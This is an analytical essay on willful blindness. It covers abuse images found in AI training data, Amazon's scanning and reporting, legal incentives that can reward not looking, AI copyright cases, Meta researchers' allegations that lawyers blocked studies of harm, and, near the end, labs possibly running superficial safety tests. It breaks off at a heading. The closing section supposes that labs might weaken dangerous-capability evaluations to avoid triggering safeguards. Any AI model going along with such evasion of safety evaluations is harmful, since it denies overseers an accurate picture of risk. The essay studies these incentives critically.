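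In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked NudeNet, a dataset researchers use to train software to detect nudity, and found images of child sexual abuse. Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor who developed PhotoDNA, commented in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* that a noble purpose did not justify the means, and that the victims had almost certainly not consented. Someone who downloads a large collection of nude pictures has a more obvious reason to wonder about the subjects' ages than someone who downloads a general web crawl. But academics who reuse a well-known dataset may assume that its creators or earlier users have checked it, and an honest belief that the images were legal would rule out willful blindness.

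Licences are a good test of how often people check what they reuse. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced datasets on Hugging Face to the models that developers trained on them, and to applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They focused on items labelled with one of three popular licences that allow almost any use, provided the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. They used software to search each item's files for the licence text, and counted it as present if at least 90 percent of the wording was there.

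Of 1,015 datasets with such a label, 96.5 percent lacked the text, and only 2.3 percent had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications, 74 percent had both, so including them is evidently feasible. Among models trained on datasets that had both, only 28 percent preserved the dataset's notice.

Developers may have had permission even where the file is missing, since the owner may have intended the label to be enough. But the missing files show that thousands of developers relied on a label without opening the folder, a check that takes a few seconds. It is hard to believe that all of them suspected a problem and preferred not to know, so a prosecutor would need evidence that sets a particular company apart, such as a lawyer's warning that it ignored.

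### Amazon, which did look

Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before using it to train its models. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports from companies that had ticked a box marked "Generative AI", and about 380,000 of them came from Amazon. *The New York Times* ran a story saying that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet.

Most of the reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, describes how Bloomberg discovered this in January 2026. Amazon was reporting matches that its scanner had found in its training data. Many of the pictures were harmless, because Amazon had set the scanner to accept loose matches so as not to miss anything. The first accounts had wrongly said that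 all of them were known abuse images.

Amazon (2026) gave the full figures in an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The company said it had detected, removed and reported 1,098,047 possible abuse images in 2025. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.60 percent were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The scanner's precision, meaning the share of its flags that were correct, was therefore 4,376 / 1,098,047, or about 0.4 percent. Only one flag in 251 was right. This sounds like a broken tool, but low precision is hard to avoid when the target is so rare. If a fraction *p* of images are illegal, and a scanner catches a share *r* of them while wrongly flagging a share *f* of the innocent ones, then:

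precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose *p* is 3,226 in 5.85 billion, the rate of suspected images in LAION-5B, and the scanner catches them all but wrongly flags one innocent picture in 10,000. Few image classifiers are that accurate, yet this one would raise about 585,000 false alarms, and its precision would be only 0.55 percent. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent picture in 1.8 million. Amazon didn't reveal how many images it scanned, so outsiders can't calculate its actual error rate.

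A company can make up for low precision by having people review the flags before it reports them. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 1,098,047 would take about 9,150 hours, or a year of full-time work for four to five people. The work is distressing and needs legal safeguards, but a company of Amazon's size can afford it. Amazon had people review the flags only after it had sent the reports. Thiel, who had far less money, sent his matches to the Canadian Centre for checking before he published a count.

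NCMEC had good reason to be annoyed. It told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its fingerprint, and that it had learned about the false positives only in January. Pfefferkorn called Amazon "irresponsible" for burdening NCMEC this way, but also criticized NCMEC's reporting form for using the same tick box for AI-generated images and real ones found in training data. Pfefferkorn objected to how Amazon reported its findings, but gave the company credit for trying to keep abuse images out of its models.

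Even so, Amazon drew the criticism, and it was the company that had checked its data. For six months, the public had reason to think that Amazon's AI products were producing abuse images on a huge scale, and then a senator demanded an explanation. An NCMEC official said that all the other companies' AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". A company might report very little because its data is clean, because someone else has already filtered it, or because the company never scans it. US law requires companies to report abuse images they become aware of but not to search for them.

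In its letter, Amazon said it had confirmed more than 4,000 known abuse images in one year of scanning public web data, the same kind of source that many of its competitors use. A company that now trains on unscanned images from the open web can still say it doesn't know which ones are illegal, but it will have more trouble saying it never suspected that any were.

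## Does the law reward companies for not looking?

Amazon created problems for itself by scanning its training data, which no law required it to do. Several areas of American law can penalize a company for looking, because its duties or the damages it owes depend on what it knows. The willful blindness doctrine corrects this only when a court finds that a company deliberately avoided knowing, so a company that doesn't expect such a finding may be better off not looking.

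### A duty to report, but none to search

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they have "actual knowledge" of it. It does not require them to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for it. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined, and Congress raised the maximum fines in 2024. According to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users now faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one. A provider that reports must also preserve the material securely for a year. A provider that never scans is much less likely to incur either duty.

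Congress tried to make reporting safer in a neighbouring section, which shields providers from most lawsuits and charges over how they report and preserve the material, unless they act intentionally or recklessly. Section 2258A leaves the details of a report to the provider's discretion, which helps explain why Amazon's reports could contain so little. The duty to report covers companies that provide communication or computing services to others, so a lab that only downloads images and trains a model on them may have no such duty.

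The lab still has to worry about possession. *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the reporting rule, also makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images. A lab that only suspects there are illegal images among a billion files may not knowingly possess any particular one, but after a scan it knows which files they are. The law offers a defense to people who promptly destroy or report what they find, but only if they had fewer than three images, so it is little help to a lab scanning a web crawl.

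Testing a finished image generator is harder still. The direct way to test whether it can produce child abuse images is to prompt it for them, but if it produces any, the tester may have created illegal material, since federal law also covers computer-generated images that look like real children. Developers can test indirectly, for example by checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce pornography. Indirect tests give less certainty, but a developer who avoids the direct test so as not to create illegal images is obeying the law.

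A prosecutor could argue that a willfully blind provider has "actual knowledge", since the Supreme Court wrote in *Global-Tech* that such people "in effect" have it. The argument is plausible against a provider that received a tip about a particular file and refused to open it. It is much weaker against one that never scanned, because Congress expressly allowed providers not to scan.

### The bulletin board that moderated

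Early internet services faced the same problem with defamation. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), CompuServe, an online service, carried a gossip newsletter that an outside firm wrote and uploaded without anyone at CompuServe reading it first. A federal judge ruled in CompuServe's favour, comparing it to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains.

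Four years later, a New York judge decided *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people to enforce its rules. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had exercised editorial control. Publishers can be liable for what they print even if they didn't know it was defamatory. Prodigy's efforts to moderate its boards therefore left it more exposed to liability than CompuServe.

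Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post and protects services that remove material in good faith. This ended the penalty for moderating. But it also protects services that never moderate, so a service needs some other reason to look, such as keeping advertisers who don't want their ads to appear beside abuse.

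AI developers may not get this protection. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) notes serious doubts about whether Section 230 covers a model's outputs, because the system generates them itself. Courts have also begun to allow claims based on a service's design rather than its users' posts.

### Paying more for having known

A developer that copies a book without permission can infringe copyright even if it didn't know the book was protected. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as strict liability. They argue that the infringement is complete at the moment of copying, so deleting the file or filtering the model's outputs later doesn't undo it. They assume that unauthorized training infringes, which American courts don't always accept, since some copying is fair use.

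Ignorance doesn't excuse copyright infringement, but it can greatly reduce the damages. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. If the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000, and if the infringer had no reason to think it was infringing, the minimum falls to $200. For 1,000 books, a finding of willfulness raises the maximum from $30 million to $150 million.

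*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how large these sums can get, but it wasn't a case about deliberate ignorance. As Sidley's *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment* explains, the judge held in June 2025 that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but did not extend this to a central library that Anthropic had compiled from pirated sources. According to the judge's order, the people at Anthropic who downloaded these collections knew they were pirated. They could tell from the kind of site the files came from, without needing to inspect them.

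The case settled for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The maximum damages for willful infringement of that many books would have been more than $70 billion. A company that had received the same files from a supplier, with no indication of where they came from, could have argued for lower damages. That gives developers a reason to prefer datasets with poor records, although a buyer who deliberately asks for no records starts to look willfully blind.

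Patent law creates a similar incentive. A company can infringe a patent it has never heard of, but a judge can triple the damages if the infringement was willful, which normally requires that the company knew of the patent. Lawyers have therefore long advised engineers at technology companies not to read other companies' patents. This defeats one purpose of the patent system, which grants inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing their inventions so others can learn from them. Since a 2011 reform, plaintiffs also can't use a company's failure to get a lawyer's opinion on a patent as proof that the company infringed willfully.

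An instruction not to read patents comes closer to willful blindness than most failures to scan do, because it is a deliberate act meant to preserve ignorance. But the company usually doesn't suspect that a particular patent covers its product. An engineer may be almost certain that some patent covers part of her product without having a particular one in mind. Companies also have an innocent reason for the policy, since reading every relevant patent could take years.

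### Knowing what users do

A company's knowledge matters more when its users do the copying than when the company does. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts users' files can avoid liability if it meets certain conditions. It loses this protection if it knows that a file infringes, or knows of facts that make this apparent, and doesn't quickly remove it. Under the Act, hosts need not monitor their sites. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that courts therefore require knowledge of specific infringements, because a host that had to act on a general suspicion would have to search for infringing files.

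In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), YouTube had estimated from its own surveys that 75 to 80 percent of its streams contained copyrighted material. The Second Circuit held that this general awareness was not enough to disqualify YouTube from protection under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Although the Act does not require hosts to monitor their sites, the court held that willful blindness could count as knowledge, but only if the host was blind to specific infringements. The next year, the trial judge found no evidence of that and ruled for YouTube.

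The court thus agreed with Judge Kozinski's FedEx footnote. A host can safely estimate how much of its site is pirated, but it must remove any specific pirated clip it identifies. The rule does little for a developer that downloads its own training data, because the hosting protection covers files that users chose to upload.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) made knowledge much less important. Over two years, record labels sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing pirated music. Cox gave subscribers up to 13 strikes and terminated only 32 for infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

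The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The majority held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing some users infringe isn't enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

For a company in Cox's position, this largely removes the advantage of not looking, since a provider that reads every notice is no more liable than one that reads none. But it also removes a reason to act on the notices. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, complained that internet providers now face no realistic prospect of liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". Ochoa adds that the majority ignored a difference between products and services. The maker of a video recorder can't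 tell which buyers will use it to infringe, but Cox had an ongoing relationship with subscribers it had been warned about.

A company that avoids looking still takes some risk. In *Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court counted the companies' failure to develop filters as evidence that they intended users to infringe, though that failure alone would not have been enough. In *Cox*, the Court also left open whether knowing about someone else's infringement makes a company's own conduct willful. Ochoa infers from the rest of the ruling that it does not.

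### Guardrails as evidence

No court appears to have held an AI developer liable on the basis of willful blindness. Judges have come close to the issue in several copyright cases, but they either inferred actual knowledge or applied a standard that didn't require it.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers argued that Anthropic was responsible when people used Claude to copy song lyrics. The judge first dismissed this claim because it relied on unidentified users who might ask for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The publishers then rewrote their complaint to focus on Anthropic's guardrails, the filters that limit what Claude can output. They alleged that Anthropic built the guardrails after detecting lyrics in Claude's answers, collected prompts and outputs to improve them, learned of each prompt that triggered them, and studied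 cases where they failed.

In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that these allegations, if true, showed actual knowledge of specific infringements. Anthropic denied the allegations, and the judge had not yet decided whether they were true. Anthropic had also argued that it wasn't willfully blind, but the judge didn't need to decide that question.

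This is the clearest example of how looking can hurt an AI company in court. A developer that had never filtered or studied lyrics would have given the publishers none of these arguments. But guardrails also block copied lyrics, which reduces the harm a company may have to pay for, so a developer doesn't necessarily gain by removing them. The ruling also came before *Cox*, after which knowledge of users' infringement would no longer be enough by itself.

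In their other claim, which came closer to deliberate ignorance, the publishers alleged that Anthropic's founders chose a text-extraction tool called Newspaper over another, jusText, because it was better at removing footers and copyright notices. That choice could have been meant to hide who owned the text, but engineers also have an innocent reason to remove such text, since a model learns little from reading the same footer millions of times. The judge let the claim proceed without finding that the founders wanted to hide anything. It was enough that Anthropic had a "reasonable basis to know" that removing the notices would conceal infringement, a standard under which a company gains less by staying ignorant.

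Judge Colleen McMahon applied a similarly broad standard to the AI company Cohere in November 2025. She ruled that news publishers had to allege only that Cohere had reason to know of its users' infringements, not that it actually knew of them or was willfully blind to them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) argues that this conflicts with *Global-Tech*, and cites an earlier case against Cox in which the Fourth Circuit required at least willful blindness. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* makes the disagreement less important, since even actual knowledge isn't enough without intent.

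Judges have since started to apply *Cox* to AI companies. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), authors alleged that the chip maker NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading The Pile, a text collection that included about 196,640 books. The judge held that they had adequately alleged knowledge, because NVIDIA had itself trained models on The Pile. Training on a dataset doesn't prove that anyone examined it, but The Pile's creators had publicly listed the books among its contents. The claim survived *Cox* because the authors challenged only the scripts, not NVIDIA's whole software platform, and said the scripts had no use except to speed up infringement.

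Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) also discusses a photographer who sent X, formerly Twitter, more than 100 requests to remove his pictures. He alleges that the company ignored them, and a judge let his claims proceed. The law firm concludes that *Cox* doesn't protect willful blindness to specific infringements. That may be right, but the photographer had told X about the pictures, so the case is mainly about refusing to act rather than refusing to find out. The case would be a better test of willful blindness if X had told its staff not to open the requests.

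More rulings may follow. In July 2026, the image-generation company Midjourney argued that *Cox* defeats film studios' claim that it is responsible for its users' infringement, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). Outside copyright, plaintiffs also tend to allege knowledge directly. A class action described in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) accuses xAI of knowing that its chatbot could endanger women and girls and choosing to profit from it.

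### The price of a test

An example with invented figures shows when a company saves money by not looking. Suppose a product has a 30 percent chance of containing a defect that will cause harm unless the company fixes it. A reliable test for the defect costs $1 million, and fixing it costs $20 million. If the company doesn't know about the defect, it pays $10 million for the harm. If it knows and does nothing, it pays $100 million.

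A company that doesn't test pays $3 million on average (0.3 × $10 million). A company that tests pays $1 million for the test and has a 30 percent chance of needing the $20 million fix, so its average cost is $7 million. Not testing therefore saves a company $4 million on average.

Now suppose that, if the defect causes harm, there is a probability *q* that a court treats the company's failure to test as knowledge. The average cost of not testing, in millions of dollars, becomes:

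0.3 × [10(1 − *q*) + 100*q*] = 3 + 27*q*

This exceeds $7 million when *q* is greater than 4/27, or about 0.15, so a one-in-six chance of losing such a case is enough to make testing cheaper.

| Average cost | Courts never treat avoidance as knowledge | Courts do so half the time | Company pays $100m whatever it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not testing | $3m | $16.5m | $30m |
| Testing, and fixing any defect | $7m | $7m | $7m |

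The cost of the fix matters much more here than the cost of the test. Even if the test were free, choosing to test would cost $6 million on average, twice as much as not testing. But if the fix cost $5 million instead of $20 million, choosing to test would cost only $2.5 million, and the company would test even if courts always excused ignorance. This suggests that cheaper scanning tools won't persuade a company to test if it fears having to retrain a model or withdraw a product.

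The probability of a defect matters too. If it is below 1.25 percent, testing costs more than not testing even if the company always pays $100 million. At 30 percent, testing would be worthwhile with a *q* of 0.15, but the real *q* might be lower because a 30 percent suspicion may not count as a "high probability" in an American court, and the company's lawyers could say that it skipped the test to save money. The doctrine is therefore weakest against companies with moderate suspicions, even though a 30 percent chance of serious harm is well worth checking.

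The example also assumes that victims lose more than an unknowing company pays. If the defect did only $10 million of damage, the test and the $20 million fix would both be a waste. On these figures, testing and fixing is worthwhile for society only if the defect would cause more than about $23 million of damage.

Real tests can miss defects, which may make them more attractive to the company than a perfect test. Suppose a test finds only 80 percent of defects, and a company that tested but missed one still pays the lower $10 million. Testing then costs $6.4 million on average, less than with a perfect test, because the company avoids some expensive fixes. A company under pressure to test would therefore have a reason to choose a superficial test. If the company had to pay $100 million whether or not it knew about the defect, the weaker test would cost it $11.8 million on average, and it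 would prefer the perfect one.

### Negligence, reputation and insurance

Companies often have to pay for harm they didn't know they would cause. Under negligence law, a victim can argue that failing to test was itself negligent. Choi writes that a court would ask whether developers had been careful enough in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining a system. A developer couldn't excuse itself by saying it was unaware of a commonly used technique, or that the rest of the industry was just as careless. In the example, this moves the company toward the last column of the table, although a jury might still award extra damages against a company that knew about the defect and did nothing.

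This probably works better for some checks than for others. Choi doesn't think a reasonable developer would have to use research that isn't yet well established. A court could more easily fault a company for skipping a standard scan of its data than for not using an experimental interpretability method. Because experts disagree about good practice, Choi also considers judging AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors. That would give developers more freedom, but it could excuse a company for skipping a check that few others perform.

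Negligence law also has gaps. A victim must have suffered an actual injury, and courts often reject claims for purely financial losses. The victim must also show that the company's carelessness caused the injury, which may be hard if the company argues that testing wouldn't have found the problem. Choi warns that companies might try to avoid responsibility by hiring contractors to compile and clean their data. This could separate the people who see the data from the company that decides what to do about it.

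Insurers could give companies another reason to test. An insurer may have to pay for harm regardless of what its customer knew, so it could ask to see test results and charge companies more if they have none. Choi expects insurance to play a large part in any negligence system for AI. But insurers may prefer to exclude risks they can't measure rather than reward companies for testing.

Customers and investors may also trust a company more if it can show that it has looked for problems. But as Amazon found, looking can damage a company's reputation.

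Test records can help or hurt a company in court. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that OpenAI's system card, a published account of a model's safeguards and remaining risks, could weaken its defense in the *Nippon Life* case. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, by contrast, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and blame inadequate safeguards. Both can be right, because the effect of a test report depends on whether the company fixed the reported problem before releasing the product.

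## Did Meta steer its researchers away from evidence of harm?

Plaintiffs can use a company's own research against it, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage that research. Six current and former researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, say its lawyers went further than discouraging research. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about children using Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets. The group also gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, and judges have since examined some of Meta's internal messages. This is probably the best-documented dispute over whether a technology company deliberately avoided learning something.

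*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) traces the problem to 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen gave Congress internal research on how Meta's products affected teenagers' mental health. Sattizahn says Meta then assigned lawyers to researchers working on sensitive topics and required the researchers to get the lawyers' approval for their plans, data and reports. In an internal FAQ, Meta said it had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of conducting and sharing such research. Meta says it made the changes to keep research accurate and useful, but according to Savage, a company lawyer said the purpose was to "mitigate risk" to Meta.

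### Studies that never took place

After the hearing, senators sent both researchers written questions. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn answered that lawyers had often told him he could not run a study or use a method because it would be "risky" for Meta to know about the data. He said they also told him not to analyse data in ways that might make Meta's products look harmful.

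His most specific example is a survey of headset users, which found that harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men. He says a Meta lawyer then told him to remove every question about emotions or psychological well-being from his surveys. When he objected that this would make the harm harder to prevent, she allegedly replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

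If this account is right, Meta had strong grounds to expect more bad news and deliberately stopped asking. But the first result had already given it actual knowledge that some users had suffered this kind of harm. Removing the questions could only keep it from learning whether the harm was continuing or whether any remedy was working.

Savage's account is closer to pure avoidance. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she says that she was the only researcher assigned to young people in VR, and that lawyers rejected a study of the harms children experienced there as too "sensitive" or "risky". She says they never let her do research with anyone under 13, even as Meta prepared to lower the headsets' minimum age from 13 to 10. She turned to public app reviews instead, and found descriptions of children being harmed. Judge Posner thought that failing to ask can be suspicious when a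 person's duties require them to know. Savage's job was to find out, and she wanted to ask, but her colleagues allegedly stopped her.

Savage also proposed Project Horton, a study of ways to estimate users' ages, for example from the distance between their pupils. Meta approved the project and then dropped it. The company says it was already developing parental controls and a system that asked users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental tools were already public when Meta approved the study, and that children can easily enter a false date.

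Both researchers suggest a motive. Savage says that Meta must remove an account once it learns that the user is too young, which would reduce the usage figures it reports to investors. Sattizahn says a research director told him explicitly that with better age data Meta would probably have to remove many accounts. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, later made a similar accusation about Meta's other platforms. *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he told a jury Meta took this approach to children under 13.

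Meta calls the researchers' account a "false narrative" assembled from a few examples. It says it never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13, that research leaders, not lawyers, decide which studies to pursue, and that it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. The researchers reply that they never alleged a blanket ban. Sattizahn says the six whistleblowers carried out many of the 180 studies themselves, under the restrictions they complain about. Savage adds that Meta may approve a study and never conduct it, as happened with Project Horton.

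The figure of 180 shows that Meta didn't refuse to study safety in VR altogether. It can't show whether lawyers removed the most important questions, and a list of rejected proposals would be better evidence of that. Some refusals may also have had an innocent explanation. Research with young children requires parental consent and careful handling of their data, so a lawyer could call it "risky" without wanting to keep Meta ignorant. That explanation fits the survey of headset users much less well, because Sattizahn says Meta told him it didn't "want" the data on emotional harm and that the data was too risky for it to know.

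### Erasing and rewording what researchers found

In the most serious allegation, Sattizahn says the team learned on a research trip to Germany that children too young to use the headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos. He says Meta told him to erase the evidence. According to Savage, a mother in the interview at issue urged her elder son to keep talking about how his younger brother used VR.

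Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed this. It said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with COPPA, the US law on children's online data, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In its view, companies must delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. The researchers respond that these laws apply only if someone collects data directly from a child or records details that identify the child. They say they did neither, and that the mother had consented anyway.

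Their reading of European law may be too narrow. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it, and a recording of a boy's family might identify him. That would be a reason to remove identifying details, or perhaps to destroy the recording, but it is harder to see why Meta would also have to erase an anonymous note saying that a child had received sexual demands.

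Deleting evidence, whatever the reason, conceals knowledge rather than avoiding it, so it is not willful blindness. The researchers had already heard about the abuse, and whoever ordered them to erase the evidence presumably knew enough to want it gone. Deletion can still create plausible deniability.

Rewording a report also conceals knowledge, since an editor has to understand a finding to soften it. Sattizahn says lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published at Meta after Haugen's disclosures. He also says Meta told him to present the harms he had measured in its headsets as an industry-wide problem. Meta denies that its lawyers ever edit research results.

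The distinction between avoiding knowledge and concealing it is harder to draw inside a large company, because a lawyer who softens a report may keep its findings from the executives who read it. If the executives set up the review for that purpose, they are avoiding knowledge with the help of subordinates who conceal it. Sattizahn also alleges that Meta had outside contractors keep reports of harm so that it could claim not to know what was in them. That would be concealment if anyone at Meta read the reports, and avoidance otherwise.

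### When a lawyer's advice stops being secret

Much of the evidence about Meta's lawyers is hard for a court to use, because attorney-client privilege normally lets clients keep legal advice secret. The privilege allows people to speak frankly to their lawyers, who may then talk them out of breaking the law. The crime-fraud exception removes it when a client uses a lawyer's help to do wrong. In Washington, DC, the party seeking the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud, and that the advice was misused. Courts there also apply the exception to other misconduct that seriously undermines the legal process.

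The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over its effects on teenagers. During the case, Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The documents were messages from November 2022 to July 2023 in which researchers passed on what Meta's lawyers had told them. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them in private and described them in the *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025.

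In two of the documents, the lawyers advised researchers to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third was about the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits against Meta. The fourth was about a presentation researchers had planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. The lawyers' advice in the four documents included the words "remove", "block" and "limit". Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine.

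Williams rejected the District's other arguments, including that Meta had given up its privilege by talking publicly about its research. But Meta was already facing related lawsuits in federal court in California when it received the advice, and she found probable cause to believe that it had sought and followed the advice in order to obscure its liability in those cases. She ordered Meta to produce the documents.

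Most of this advice is evidence of concealment, because it was about removing passages that showed what Meta already knew. Only the advice to block or redesign studies could have kept the company from learning something new, and a redesigned study might still have found it.

Williams also wrote in a footnote that she had found only probable cause, and that whether Meta in fact acted on the advice to commit misconduct was not before her. Probable cause was enough to decide whether the District could see four documents. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that no research findings were deleted or destroyed, a denial that doesn't cover a study that lawyers blocked before it produced any findings.

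Meta's supporters reasonably worry about the precedent. Companies constantly ask lawyers how to reduce their liability, and few would ask candidly if a judge could treat the answer as misconduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, called the ruling an expansion of the exception and urged the DC Court of Appeals to reverse it. In July 2026 the court declined to intervene because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", but that doesn't establish that the ruling was right.

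Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who decided disputes over evidence in the California lawsuits, refused to apply the crime-fraud exception in two rulings. In January 2026, he held that it did not cover certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In an order unsealed in June, he reached the same result for messages in which lawyers urged changes to a slide deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). Kang kept the messages secret but ordered Meta to produce the original deck.

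That may matter more to the plaintiffs than the messages, because they can compare the original with the later version. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversaw the California lawsuits, made the same point in August. If a lawyer has a researcher turn report A into report A1, the instruction may be privileged, but the researcher can still testify about what was in A.

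This method can't reveal a study that never took place, since there is no first version to compare. Courts are therefore better able to expose findings that a company hid than research that it avoided. Gonzalez Rogers made avoidance somewhat easier to expose by saying that she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not privileged. Under that approach, a researcher could probably testify that a lawyer had removed questions from a survey.

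### The trials and the settlement

Sattizahn has testified before at least two juries. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that in February he told jurors in New Mexico that a company lawyer was present at every stage of his research and had the "final word". In August he told a Tennessee jury about the deletion in Germany, and said that in his hotel room there he began downloading documents for Congress. He did not testify in a Los Angeles trial after the judge limited what he could say about Meta's lawyers.

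The New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to estimate how many minors had used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks. They could reach that verdict without deciding whether Meta had avoided or suppressed research.

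The judgment also cites much research that Meta did carry out. An internal document from June 2019 reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and another from June 2023 covered young people's well-being. Meta was still measuring some harms to teenagers on Instagram well after Haugen's disclosures. For those harms, the evidence points to actual knowledge, so the states did not need to prove willful blindness. Justice Kennedy had made a similar point in *Global-Tech*.

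In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland. Meta asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to stop Sattizahn from discussing its lawyers' advice. She refused a blanket ban, but told the states to stick to specific incidents and said that trying to "impugn the entire process" was inappropriate. She doubted that VR research was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. She also said she hadn't heard Béjar, who had already testified, say that anyone asked him to change his research.

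Meta settled during the trial's second week. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the agreement covered claims by 47 states and that an independent auditor will assess Meta's new safety features. Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that Meta must also get better at identifying users under 13 and teenagers who claim to be adults. Meta will therefore have to collect the kind of age information that Savage wanted for the headsets, though the agreement concerns Facebook and Instagram.

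Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* reports that the settlement also resolved the District of Columbia's lawsuit. That case will therefore not decide whether Meta acted on its lawyers' advice. The claim that Meta blocked studies to stay ignorant remains an allegation, though researchers have made it in detail and under oath. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to the privacy group EPIC. To prove in one of them that Meta avoided learning of harm, plaintiffs would need evidence about a particular study, such as a rejected proposal and testimony about why a lawyer rejected it.

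## Do AI labs avoid testing and interpreting their models in order to stay ignorant?

The suspicion that AI labs avoid testing their models rests mostly on an argument about incentives, whereas Meta's researchers could describe specific studies that lawyers had allegedly blocked.

Suppose a lab has almost finished a new model. Its safety framework, the published rules on which test results require which precautions, calls for stronger security and misuse filters if the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. If a thorough test shows that it could, the lab has to delay the release or openly break its own rules. If the lab runs only a superficial test, it can release the model on time and truthfully report that it found no such ability. Some legal duties also begin when a developer discovers a problem. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires developers to report a critical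 safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

The argument has three premises:

1. A bad test result costs a lab more than having no result.
2. The lab decides which tests to run and how thoroughly.
3. Outsiders can't see that a lab never ran a test.

If all three are true, labs will tend not to look. But an incentive doesn't show that anyone acted on it, let alone that anyone was willfully blind.

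### Is ignorance really cheaper?

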